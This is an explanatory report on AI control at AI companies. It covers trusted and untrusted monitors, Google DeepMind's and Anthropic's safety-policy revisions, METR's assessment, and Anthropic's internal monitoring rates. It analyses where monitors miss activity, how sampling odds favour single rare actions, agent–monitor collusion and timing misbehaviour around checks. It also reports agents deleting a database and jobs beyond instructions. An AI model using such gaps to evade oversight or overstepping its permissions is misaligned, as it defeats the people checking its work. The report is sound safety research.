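# AI control inside AI companies: from research proposal to monitoring of internal agents

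## What AI control means and why companies apply it to their own agents

AI control is the attempt to prevent serious harm from an AI system even if that system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims or takes actions that its developer and user did not intend. The system is usually an agent, which carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a browser. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, set out the approach in December 2023. By July 2026, it had its own chapter in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a statement of research priorities in AI safety.

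AI companies have the most immediate use for AI control. Their agents write code and run experiments, some of them on models unavailable outside the company, and sabotage of this work could affect the next model as well as the current one.

### Alignment and control

Alignment is work on the model's aims. If it succeeds completely, the agent never attempts anything its developer would object to. Control is mostly work on what surrounds the model, and is meant to make harmful attempts fail when alignment has fallen short. *AI Control*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, presents the two as complementary lines of defence.

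Companies need a second line of defence because developers cannot determine a model's aims from its code. The model's behaviour comes from learned patterns that human experts cannot fully interpret. Training that seems to have removed a dangerous behaviour may only have made it rarer, and CSET points out that it is unclear in any given case which has happened. In *AI Control*, a talk on agents inside AI companies, Phuong (2025) assumes that every running copy of the model is misaligned and requires the whole system to stay safe anyway. This assumption sets a standard for the safeguards and is not a forecast about the model. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research presented the same standard to security specialists in *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care*, saying that crucial safeguards should hold up against AIs that are carefully trying to subvert them.

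AI control is similar to how a bank guards against dishonest tellers. The bank checks references before hiring, but it also counts the cash drawers every evening, requires a second signature on large transfers and limits who has keys. These rules apply to honest tellers too, because the bank can't be sure who is honest. Testing a model before use is like the reference check, and control is like the cash count and the second signature.

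Organisations that handle secrets already work this way. A retired FBI special agent, Kelly (2025), in *[Fireside Chat] Control & Computer Security*, described vetting before employment, monitoring afterwards and a plan for when something goes wrong, and stressed that security always means giving up some convenience.

The comparison is inexact in two ways. A bank's tellers are different people, so one teller's theft is little evidence about the rest, but a company's agents will tend to be copies of whichever model is best at the job. If that model is misaligned, Phuong notes, so is a large part of the AI workforce. The second difference helps the company. Giving an employee a staged chance to steal raises questions of entrapment and constitutional rights, as Kelly explained, while adversarial testing works well on systems.

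According to *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security and AI, many established practices for managing human insiders have only limited empirical support. The comparison with a bank is therefore a decent guide to what kinds of safeguard to build, but not to how well they will work.

### Trusted and untrusted monitoring

A company with many agents cannot have people read everything they do. CSET gives the example of a company with thousands of agents writing code and running experiments around the clock, where staff could not go through every code change and log. Phuong expects each person to manage tens or hundreds of agents, which would also be too many to review in full. Another model therefore has to do most of the reading, which raises the question of whether people can rely on that model.

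In trusted monitoring, a weaker model that the developer judges unlikely to deceive it reviews a stronger model's work. Phuong cautions that developers can currently establish this trust in only one way, by showing that the monitor lacks the capabilities it would need for deception or strategic reasoning. But a weaker monitor also misses more. She expects the gap between the best trusted model and the models companies want to use to keep growing, and at some point the trusted monitor will no longer be very useful.

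In untrusted monitoring, the reviewer is a model too capable for the company to assume it is honest. It can understand more of what the agent is doing than a weaker monitor could. But it might share the agent's unintended aims (it could be another copy of the same model) and pass work it should flag, so the company needs further safeguards against collusion between the two. In May 2025, Phuong still called this an open research problem.

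A company that announces "AI reviews the work of our agents" leaves out the important details of which model does the reviewing and why anyone should believe its verdicts.

Either kind of monitor may also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. This can expose a harmful plan before the agent carries it out. It helps only if the reasoning stays readable and matches what drives the model's behaviour, and neither is guaranteed.

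### The parts of a control system

Monitoring is the part that gets the attention, but a company needs more than a monitor. The main parts are these:

- Automated review by another model, which reads an agent's actions and flags the suspicious ones. How much this is worth depends heavily on coverage, the share of internal agent activity that the monitoring system examines.
- The choice of a trusted or an untrusted reviewer, with the trade-off between honesty and ability just described.
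- Human review of flagged work. A flag that nobody reads protects nothing. Phuong imagined a hierarchy of increasingly powerful models sifting the logs and passing the worst cases up to people; in May 2025 she did not think AI companies had such a process in place.
- Checks before an action rather than after it. CSET mentions an agent that deleted a software company's live database, against explicit instructions to wait for human approval. A monitor that reads the log the next morning can explain such a loss but cannot prevent it. On the other hand, a check that holds up every action slows all the harmless work too.
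- Limits on access. Security engineers speak of least privilege, which means giving each actor the minimum permissions its task requires. An agent might propose a change to the company's code, for instance, while only a person can make the change permanent.
- Adversarial testing of the safeguards, in which a team has a model play the misaligned agent on purpose and measures whether the defences catch it.
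- Safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a model is acceptably safe. The results of the adversarial tests are a natural part of that evidence.

Most of these measures, such as access limits and logs, are ordinary computer security with the agent treated as the intruder. A company that had never heard of AI control would have some of them anyway, so it is hard to say when a company "does" AI control. It is more useful to ask whether a given safeguard would still hold if the agent were working against it.

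Monitors use computing power that researchers would like for experiments, and reviews slow daily work. CSET doubts that companies racing one another will find these measures easy to justify.

Phuong raises a different objection: control may make companies too comfortable. A company with good monitors might knowingly run misaligned models and still think it is being safe, and control does nothing to solve the underlying problem of aligning systems more capable than people. She still considers control probably the most effective near-term way to reduce the risk, because it offers much stronger assurance than alignment or alignment testing can. It might also catch a model doing something alarming in real work, which would be better evidence of misalignment than any contrived test. Both points seem right, and they conflict only if a company treats control as a substitute for alignment.

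### Why internal deployment matters

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own models for its own work, including models it has not released. Early safety policies gave it little attention. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticizes company policies and outside evaluators for concentrating on testing models before public release. Testing at that point makes sense for cars, where the main risk is to the customer, but much less sense for a model that can do damage inside the company that built it, since staff may have been using it for months by then.

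CSET describes two ways an agent could do damage. An agent with enough freedom could use the company's computers to run unauthorised experiments, which researchers call an internal rogue deployment. Or it could covertly manipulate the training of future agents so that they share its goals. The second is worse because the harm would outlast the agent that caused it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

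Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI models, made the governance argument in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). The paper argues that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first. Those companies and independent experts say that AI systems may match or surpass human capabilities by 2030. If both claims hold, some of the largest benefits and risks will arise inside these companies, where few rules apply and the public knows little about what happens. The argument depends only on the gap between the systems a company runs internally and those it sells, not on the 2030 date. The evidence for that gap has become much stronger since the paper came out.

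Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures on how much work its agents do. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Quantity is what matters for control, though, because somebody or something has to check those lines.

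The agents also work with the systems that produce new models. In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude found the faulty setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which the company would normally expect to take two or three days. This kind of access makes agents useful to engineers, but a misaligned agent would also need it to cause harm.

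Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated Claude reviewer already checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. When the company ran the reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, but those bugs were unintentional. The result does not show how well the reviewer would catch code that an agent had written to evade review, particularly when the agent and the reviewer are both Claude models.

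### METR's findings of November 2026

Until late 2026, outsiders mostly had to take such numbers on trust. Then Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, which METR worked on from 12 August to 29 October. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, the material available to METR included benchmark scores for internal models, training compute figures, staff surveys and about 15 interviews with key employees.

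METR's main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's best guess that the use of AI in research and development accounts for around 80% of the acceleration, though METR considers that number very uncertain too.

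Much of the evidence came from unreleased models. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that their training runs finished in July, in August to September, and in September to October. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, which was released. METR's figure is higher because it counted the unreleased models, so an estimate based only on public models would have been too low.

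In informal polls, staff with the most capable internal model rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR regarded this as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up is not the same as the company's. The benchmark index may also exaggerate progress on messier work, because it covers tasks that are easy to grade. Staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

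A bigger difficulty is that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the cuts by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That may well be true, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement.

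Even so, the access let METR compare Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 (a company's assessment of the severe risks its models pose and the safeguards in place) with a private version and other internal data. According to an Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, METR concluded that the public text "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

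Two weeks later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that models anyone can use were also improving fast, in abilities that are getting harder to measure.

### Four grades of evidence

A public risk report can understate the pace of research, so public accounts of safeguards need careful reading too. The evidence behind claims about AI control inside companies varies widely, and it helps to sort the claims into four grades.

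The weakest is a promise to apply a measure, perhaps once the company's models reach some level of capability. Companies typically make these promises in their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Critics can hold a company to such a promise, but it is not evidence that the measure exists yet.

A measure counts as "reported in use" when the company says it uses the measure on real internal work, as Anthropic does for its automated code reviewer. Companies have good reasons to avoid outright falsehoods in such statements, but they choose which details to give, and they can easily leave out how much work the measure covers or which model does the reviewing.

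Measures that an outsider has checked come next. METR's *Featured Research* lists a March 2026 adversarial test of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and reviews of several of the company's risk reports. METR takes no payment for this work, but companies give it model access and usage credits. The value of any such check depends on what the reviewer could see and who could cut the text before publication. Reviewing a company's written argument is also a weaker check than trying to defeat its monitors.

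Finally, a real incident may test a measure. METR's list also includes an August 2026 investigation into how OpenAI's agents behaved when they hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No company designs or schedules such a test, so it is hard to dismiss as artificial. But the evidence from incidents is skewed, because failures become public far more readily than cases where a monitor quietly stopped an agent. An incident also tests only the safeguards that the particular agent faced.

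## What company safety frameworks promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers that have published a safety framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. A common element is the capability threshold, the level of ability that triggers new safeguards. But a threshold can concern biological weapons or hacking rather than misaligned agents, so a company's presence on the list is little evidence of how it approaches AI control. The clauses that deal with control are better evidence. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each rewritten theirs more than once, and the changes show that a single word can greatly alter what a company promises.

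Company safety frameworks mix firm promises with intentions and examples. Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, which anyone can check from the publication dates. It "aims" to keep redactions in those reports to a minimum, which is only an intention. Google DeepMind writes that its safeguards "may include" monitoring and escalation, so these are examples, and the company could omit both without breaking a promise.

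### Google DeepMind's revisions

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) addressed "deceptive alignment", the company's term for the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control. The company expressed no view on how likely this is. The framework defined two levels of ability. A model at the lower level understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, the company could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. For this level, the company planned to use an automated monitor to read the model's chain of thought in high-stakes deployments, and it called this an effective mitigation. A model at the higher level would pose the same danger even with its chain of thought monitored, and for that level the company proposed only future research.

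Google DeepMind took its test of success directly from AI control. A developer should argue, in a safety case, that the risk is low enough for safe deployment even if the model were trying to undermine human control. A red team should then test the monitoring in "control evaluations", a term for which the company cited Redwood Research's December 2023 paper in a footnote. The developer could argue either that the model was unable to do serious damage or that a monitor had passed such an evaluation. Once neither argument worked, the model was considered to have reached the higher level. This was a good rule because it tied the next step to whether the safeguard had failed rather than to a benchmark score.

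However, the passage uses soft wording, describing what developers "should" do and what the company "expects" its own approach to look like. According to the introduction, Google DeepMind's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) was firmer about research automation than version 2.0, but looser about misalignment. It set two thresholds for machine learning research. A model reaches the lower one when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate, and the higher one when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Once a model reaches either threshold, the company may begin a large internal deployment only after its governance function has judged the safety case adequate.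 Version 2.0 required that kind of review only before general public release.

This was a real duty about internal deployment. Google DeepMind gave two reasons for it that relate to control: models this good at research may also be better at undermining human control, and the company would have an incentive to use them more widely.

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind kept the two misalignment levels from February but labelled the whole section on misalignment "illustrative only". It had previously described chain-of-thought monitoring as an effective mitigation, but now called it "one possible mitigation" that it "may" apply. The company gave no criteria for deciding when the risk was acceptable. It removed the passage on control evaluations, along with a sentence in version 2.0 saying that it might put deployment or further development on hold if its available safeguards fell short. It also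 made the threshold for faster AI progress less specific. In February it had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, but in September it referred only to "historical rates".

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, released in April 2026, merged misalignment and machine learning research into one risk area. It also introduced "tracked" capability levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One of these covers stealth and situational awareness. Its definition repeats that of the lower misalignment level in the earlier versions almost word for word, but the company now attaches consequences to that level. Version 3.1 drops the higher level, which covered models that can evade monitoring of their reasoning.

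When a model reaches the tracked level, Google DeepMind commits to periodically assessing the remaining misalignment risk, taking high-risk internal use into account. If it finds the risk from internal deployment unacceptable without further safeguards, it commits to applying them. The framework names only one such safeguard, chain-of-thought monitoring, and gives it as an example. Google DeepMind therefore decides whether the model has reached the level, whether the risk is acceptable and which safeguards to add. The framework doesn't show whether the company monitors any internal agents.

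Version 3.1 also gives Google DeepMind an option at the tracked level that version 2.0 did not. The company may accept the risk if its safeguards are good enough, or if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the propensities that would make misalignment a material risk. Version 2.0 had called for a safety case that would hold even if the model were trying to undermine control. Under version 3.1, evidence that the model is well aligned can replace a tested monitor. This may be reasonable for a lower level of harm, but evidence about a model's aims is the kind developers find hardest to get. Google DeepMind does not offer the same option for its two research thresholds, where a safety case remains compulsory.

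### What "high-risk internal deployment" leaves out

Under section 3 of version 3.1, deployment safeguards "may include" limits on what a model can do, monitoring, auditing and alignment training. The framework's rules on accepting risk require these safeguards "only for external deployment and high-risk internal deployment, not further development." Most of what the framework promises about internal agents depends on the exclusions for further development and for internal deployment that is not high-risk.

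Google DeepMind defines high-risk internal deployments as uses by Google employees that could enable severe threat scenarios, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating machine learning research. Version 3.0 of its framework had referred to "large scale" internal deployment without defining it. The new test is better in one respect, because it covers a few engineers giving an agent control over security systems, even if hardly anyone else uses the model. But a model that thousands of employees use for everyday programming might not count. Much depends on when assistance becomes automation. An agent that repairs a crashing training job at an engineer's request, like the one in Anthropic's example, could count as either, and the company decides which.

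The second exclusion is further development. The framework allows Google DeepMind to keep training a model that has reached one of these levels without the deployment safeguards in place. If a training run produces a model past the research threshold, researchers might test it, train it further and let it practise tasks with tools before any employee uses it for real work. The framework doesn't require the company to monitor the model at those stages. But an agent that can run code during training can already do damage if its environment is less isolated than its developers believe.

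The main protection that extends to development is security for the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). For the two research thresholds, Google DeepMind recommends security levels 3 and 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, or whatever level it judges adequate. It notes that these measures also guard against a model copying itself out of the company. They would do little to stop an agent that stays inside and writes subtly harmful code.

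The timing of assessments is also a problem. Google DeepMind promises a full capability assessment before a new model's first external deployment, but it sets no comparable deadline for a model that only employees use. The company says it manages risk throughout development, and it sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the critical levels to get early notice. A model past a threshold also needs a review before high-risk internal use, so somebody has presumably checked its abilities by then. But the firm deadline is still the public release, an emphasis METR criticised in January 2025.

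*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 revision, concludes that the revision improves the framework overall but has a thin governance section and still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. A comparison with version 2.0 supports the criticism of governance. That version, from February 2025, named the bodies that would approve the company's response plans, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, while the 2026 revision refers to an "appropriate governance function" without naming any body.

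### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Anthropic's policy used to make a much firmer promise. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated the company's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that would keep the risks below acceptable levels. Under the original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

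The important clause for AI control concerned AI R&D-4, a threshold that a model would reach once it could do the entire job of a junior, remote-only Anthropic researcher. Anthropic then had to develop an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. In AI control terms, this was a safety case for misalignment, and it would cover the model's capabilities, evidence about its alignment, and safeguards such as monitoring.

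On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that confidently ruling out that it had was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. When it launched its previous model, Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than that one, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 on the same day as the announcement. It had therefore done much of the work needed for an affirmative case before its policy required one.

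Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole policy. It dropped the unconditional promise about safeguards and the threshold that required a case on misalignment. Anthropic gave its reasoning in the policy, and it remains in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company argued that the overall risk depends on many developers. If one paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

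That argument is serious when applied to pausing, but it is a weaker reason for dropping the affirmative case. Writing down why an internal agent is unlikely to sabotage the company's work takes staff time, but it would not by itself have given competitors the lead. The risk reports introduced with version 3.0 restore much of that analysis, under different conditions.

### Anthropic's current rules on internal models

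Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It lists both side by side for each threshold, and they differ widely for misaligned AI.

The relevant threshold in Anthropic's framework covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems used inside major AI companies, where they could manipulate the training of their successors or the evidence about their own safety. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. The argument would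 probably draw on compartmentalisation, code review, monitoring of internal use, and evidence that the models do not tend to deceive.

At the same threshold, Anthropic itself commits to describing in its risk reports its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring practices and the overall risk. It expects to meet the industry standard continually, including on monitoring, but does not guarantee that it will.

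The plan is more ambitious at the threshold for automated research, where Anthropic writes that it will achieve an "eyes on everything" state for internal AI development. It would log all critical development activities and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, a category that explicitly includes AI systems. This is the closest thing to a promise of full coverage in the two companies' current texts. But the column that contains it only summarises commitments made elsewhere, and the detailed goals are in a separate document called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes those as public goals against which it will grade its progress and "not hard commitments", so the "we will" in the policy amounts to a target.

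The threshold is hard to pin down. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also count a doubling in the pace of AI progress, relative to a baseline without significant AI help, if automation could plausibly explain much of the doubling and the trend pointed to further acceleration. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in late 2026 is also about twice the earlier pace, but the two figures are not directly comparable because METR's baseline is a recent period in which AI was already helping with research.

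The risk reports contain most of the duties that concern internal models:

- A report must cover every publicly deployed model. It must also cover an internal model if Anthropic has determined that its misalignment or research-automation risks significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. Any model in use for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically qualifies.
- Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any it has publicly analysed.
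- Each report must describe the safeguards in place and discuss how effective they are. It must also review decisions to deploy riskier models internally since the last report.
- If Anthropic describes a safeguard in a report, it must either keep to it or track and report noteworthy changes.

These rules are stronger than anything in Google DeepMind's text about informing the public, but each leaves Anthropic some leeway. The 30 days run from the company's determination, which has no set deadline after a model's first use, so staff could work with the model for weeks before the 30 days begin. The last rule lets the company weaken a safeguard as long as it discloses the change, although Anthropic adds that it should make a strong attempt to avoid lasting changes that significantly increase risk.

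Anthropic must commission an outside review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review at any time and must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their criticisms if they disclose nothing confidential. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it will work toward regular outside review.

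Anthropic still makes a few promises to slow down, each of which depends on what competitors do. If it has a model past the automated-research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will match or exceed those safeguards, and delay if necessary. If a competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, though it will not necessarily delay. None of these clauses requires a delay in a close race against careless competitors. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not commit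 to it.

### The argument over flexible wording

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both defend their loose wording by arguing that nobody can write good rules for models that do not exist yet. Google DeepMind says it cannot always anticipate which safeguards future models will need, so it may not settle on them until a model reaches the relevant level. Anthropic used to define safety levels by listing specific required controls, but it found these lists too rigid for future models and now prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue.

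Anthropic's experience with its first policy partly supports this defence. The policy required comprehensive capability tests every three months, but the company later concluded that this schedule had led its teams to prioritise frequent tests over better ones. The policy also required a sixfold safety buffer between current models and the danger level, but Anthropic found that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques. When it reviewed its compliance in October 2024, one of the lapses it reported was a set of evaluations completed three days late, which was visible because the rules were precise but had little to do with safety.

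Control measures can go out of date in the same way. If a framework simply required the company to monitor the chain of thought, the company could keep complying after models had learned to reason in ways that their written text does not reveal. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework handled this well. It left the choice of tool open but required that a monitor pass a test, and it treated failure as a new level of danger. The later versions still leave the choice of tool open but no longer include that test.

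The objection to flexible terms is that they leave the final decision to the company they are meant to restrain. Google DeepMind assesses the model, the remaining risk and its own adherence to the framework, and its own governance bodies review the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must also approve a report when the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparison with other developers. A third party checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but that check explicitly excludes "substantive outcomes". The third party could therefore confirm that a report appeared on schedule without assessing whether the monitoring it described was effective.

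A company can also amend its own rules. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that flexibility is the new policy's fundamental design principle. Anthropic amended the policy four more times by early July. Some changes strengthened oversight, notably the one that gave the trust its power over outside reviews. Another narrowed access to fully unredacted risk reports, which must now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive for a fast-growing company to share so widely.

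The company also redefined the automated-research threshold twice in those months, in April and July, and admits that the threshold has been hard to put into practice. Clarifying a vague term is not improper, and Anthropic records its changes publicly. But a threshold gives less assurance if the company changes it while its models are approaching it than if the company fixes it in advance.

Anthropic accepts much of the objection. Its policy says the best arrangement would probably have third parties decide which developers must make safety arguments and which of those arguments are adequate. Until something like that exists, a framework could leave the choice of monitor open and still require the company to publish its monitoring coverage, the date staff first used each new model, and the share of staged attacks its monitors caught. These requirements would not go out of date when the technology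 changed. Neither version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework nor version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy contains them.

### The parts of control in the two texts

In this table, "required" means that the company states a duty, and "mentioned" covers goals, examples and recommendations to the industry.

| Part of control | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated monitoring of internal agents | Mentioned, as an example of a safeguard the company may need to add | Mentioned, as a goal and a recommendation; describing monitoring practices is required |
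| Choice of a trusted or untrusted monitor | Omitted | Omitted |
| Coverage | Omitted as a measured share; monitoring appears only for high-risk uses | Mentioned, as the goal of logging all critical AI development and analysing the logs |
| Human review of flagged work | Mentioned only as "escalation" | Omitted |
| Checks before an action | Omitted | Mentioned, as code review in the industry recommendations |
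| Limits on agents' access | Mentioned, as a possible safeguard | Mentioned, in the industry recommendations |
| Adversarial testing of safeguards | Testing required once a model reaches a relevant level; red teaming mentioned as one method | Mentioned, as a goal for testing alignment audits |
| Safety case for internal deployment | Required for high-risk uses of models past a research threshold | Mentioned, as a recommended "strong argument"; required if Anthropic has a clear lead with a model past the automated-research threshold |
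| Regular public account of safeguards | Omitted | Required every three to six months, with redactions allowed |

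## What companies report about monitoring their own agents

Anthropic's policy requires it to describe its monitoring practices in its risk reports. According to those reports, the monitoring began as a pilot on one tool in 2025 and had become a set of monitors with very different sampling rates by August 2026. Most of this system belongs in the "reported in use" grade, and outsiders have checked only parts of it.

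Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, on 28 October 2025 as practice for duties the company might face later. It assessed Claude Opus 4 on evidence gathered up to 20 August. In February 2026, Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* and then its *Risk Report* (2026), both mainly about Claude Opus 4.6. The *Risk Report* was the first under the rewritten policy. The August 2026 report was 186 pages long and described the situation up to mid-July, including two unreleased models.

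### Which internal work the monitors cover

In the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) said that automated monitoring covered a large majority of internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and that people audited a small subset of that use. Claude Code was a sensible place to start because it was the most widely used internal tool that let models take consequential actions directly. But research teams were also testing new agent designs, which Anthropic acknowledged often had greater powers and less monitoring. It estimated that a monitor that teams could add to these agents with a trivial code change might cut the risks in the report by as much as half. If that is right, much of the risk came from these less monitored agents.

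By February 2026, Opus 4.6 was writing code, generating data and doing other work across Anthropic, sometimes with no human operator. The company's February risk report named internal monitoring as one of the main protections against sabotage, and the automated agent monitoring it listed was still the monitoring of Claude Code. Anthropic also said monitoring would matter more over time. If models routinely did significant technical work with very little human oversight, as senior staff do, it would consider harmful sabotage "highly plausible", with the likelihood depending partly on the models' goals and partly on how well the company monitored them. In its April 2026 alignment risk update, Anthropic said it hoped to improve the coverage of internal monitoring.

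The August report replaced general phrases with sampling rates. The security blog ai.rud.is lists these rates in its analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), as does Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. "Extended thinking" in this table is Anthropic's name for the mode in which a model writes out a chain of thought.

| Internal traffic | Monitor and what it reads | Share examined |
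|---|---|---|
| Output with extended thinking, from the most common agent tools | Claude Opus 4.6, output only | All |
| Other output with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.6, output only | 5% |
| Potentially impactful actions by the most common coding agents | Claude Opus 4.8, prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.8, prompt and output | 0.2% |
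| All other traffic | Claude Opus 4.8, prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The second monitor also reads anything the first one flags. According to ai.rud.is, about half of the text passing through agent tools reaches the second monitor at some point. The "all" in the first row has limits because the system covers most but not all internal users, and Anthropic excludes some non-coding uses, though it logs most of that traffic.

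A single coverage figure would be misleading here. If an agent takes ten separate harmful actions and the system samples each one independently, the monitor has about a 94% chance of reading at least one of them at a sampling rate of 25%, but only about a 2% chance at 0.2%. Sampling therefore works fairly well against an agent that misbehaves repeatedly in a common coding tool, and poorly against one that needs only a single action somewhere less common.

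### The gaps that Anthropic admits

The August report acknowledges that the monitoring misses some agent activity, and that a model that understands its own situation well could in principle predict where the gaps are. It also says there are simple ways to switch the monitoring off. The public version leaves out the specifics to keep them out of search results and future training data. ai.rud.is calls this reasonable but still counts it as a loss of transparency, which seems fair.

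When Anthropic asked Mythos 5, Model 2 (its strongest internal model at the time) and earlier models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, none of them named these. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model that had found the weaknesses and intended to exploit them would have good reason not to name them.

Predictable gaps in monitoring are worse than random ones. In the pilot report, Anthropic found Opus 4 extremely poor at timing misbehaviour around intermittent checks, but somewhat competent when monitored and unmonitored work were obviously different. Mowshowitz argues that every type of output should have some chance of review, however harmless it looks, and he objects to excluding steps in which the agent uses no tools. He also wants the monitors to flag anything they don't understand, since their current instructions tell them to look for recognisable kinds of wrongdoing.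 Random checks on everything would take few resources at a low enough rate, and the 0.02% sample could serve that purpose if Anthropic applied it consistently.

In one case in the August report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started several sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered the incident because the jobs were missing. It believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

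Anthropic says that blocking controls it has since introduced would very likely have prevented the sub-agents from skipping those checks. At the time of the report, though, offline monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. The case also suggests that gaps in monitoring and dangerous permissions can have the same cause. An employee with an unusual setup may bypass the standard tools, and so bypass both the monitor and the permission checks.

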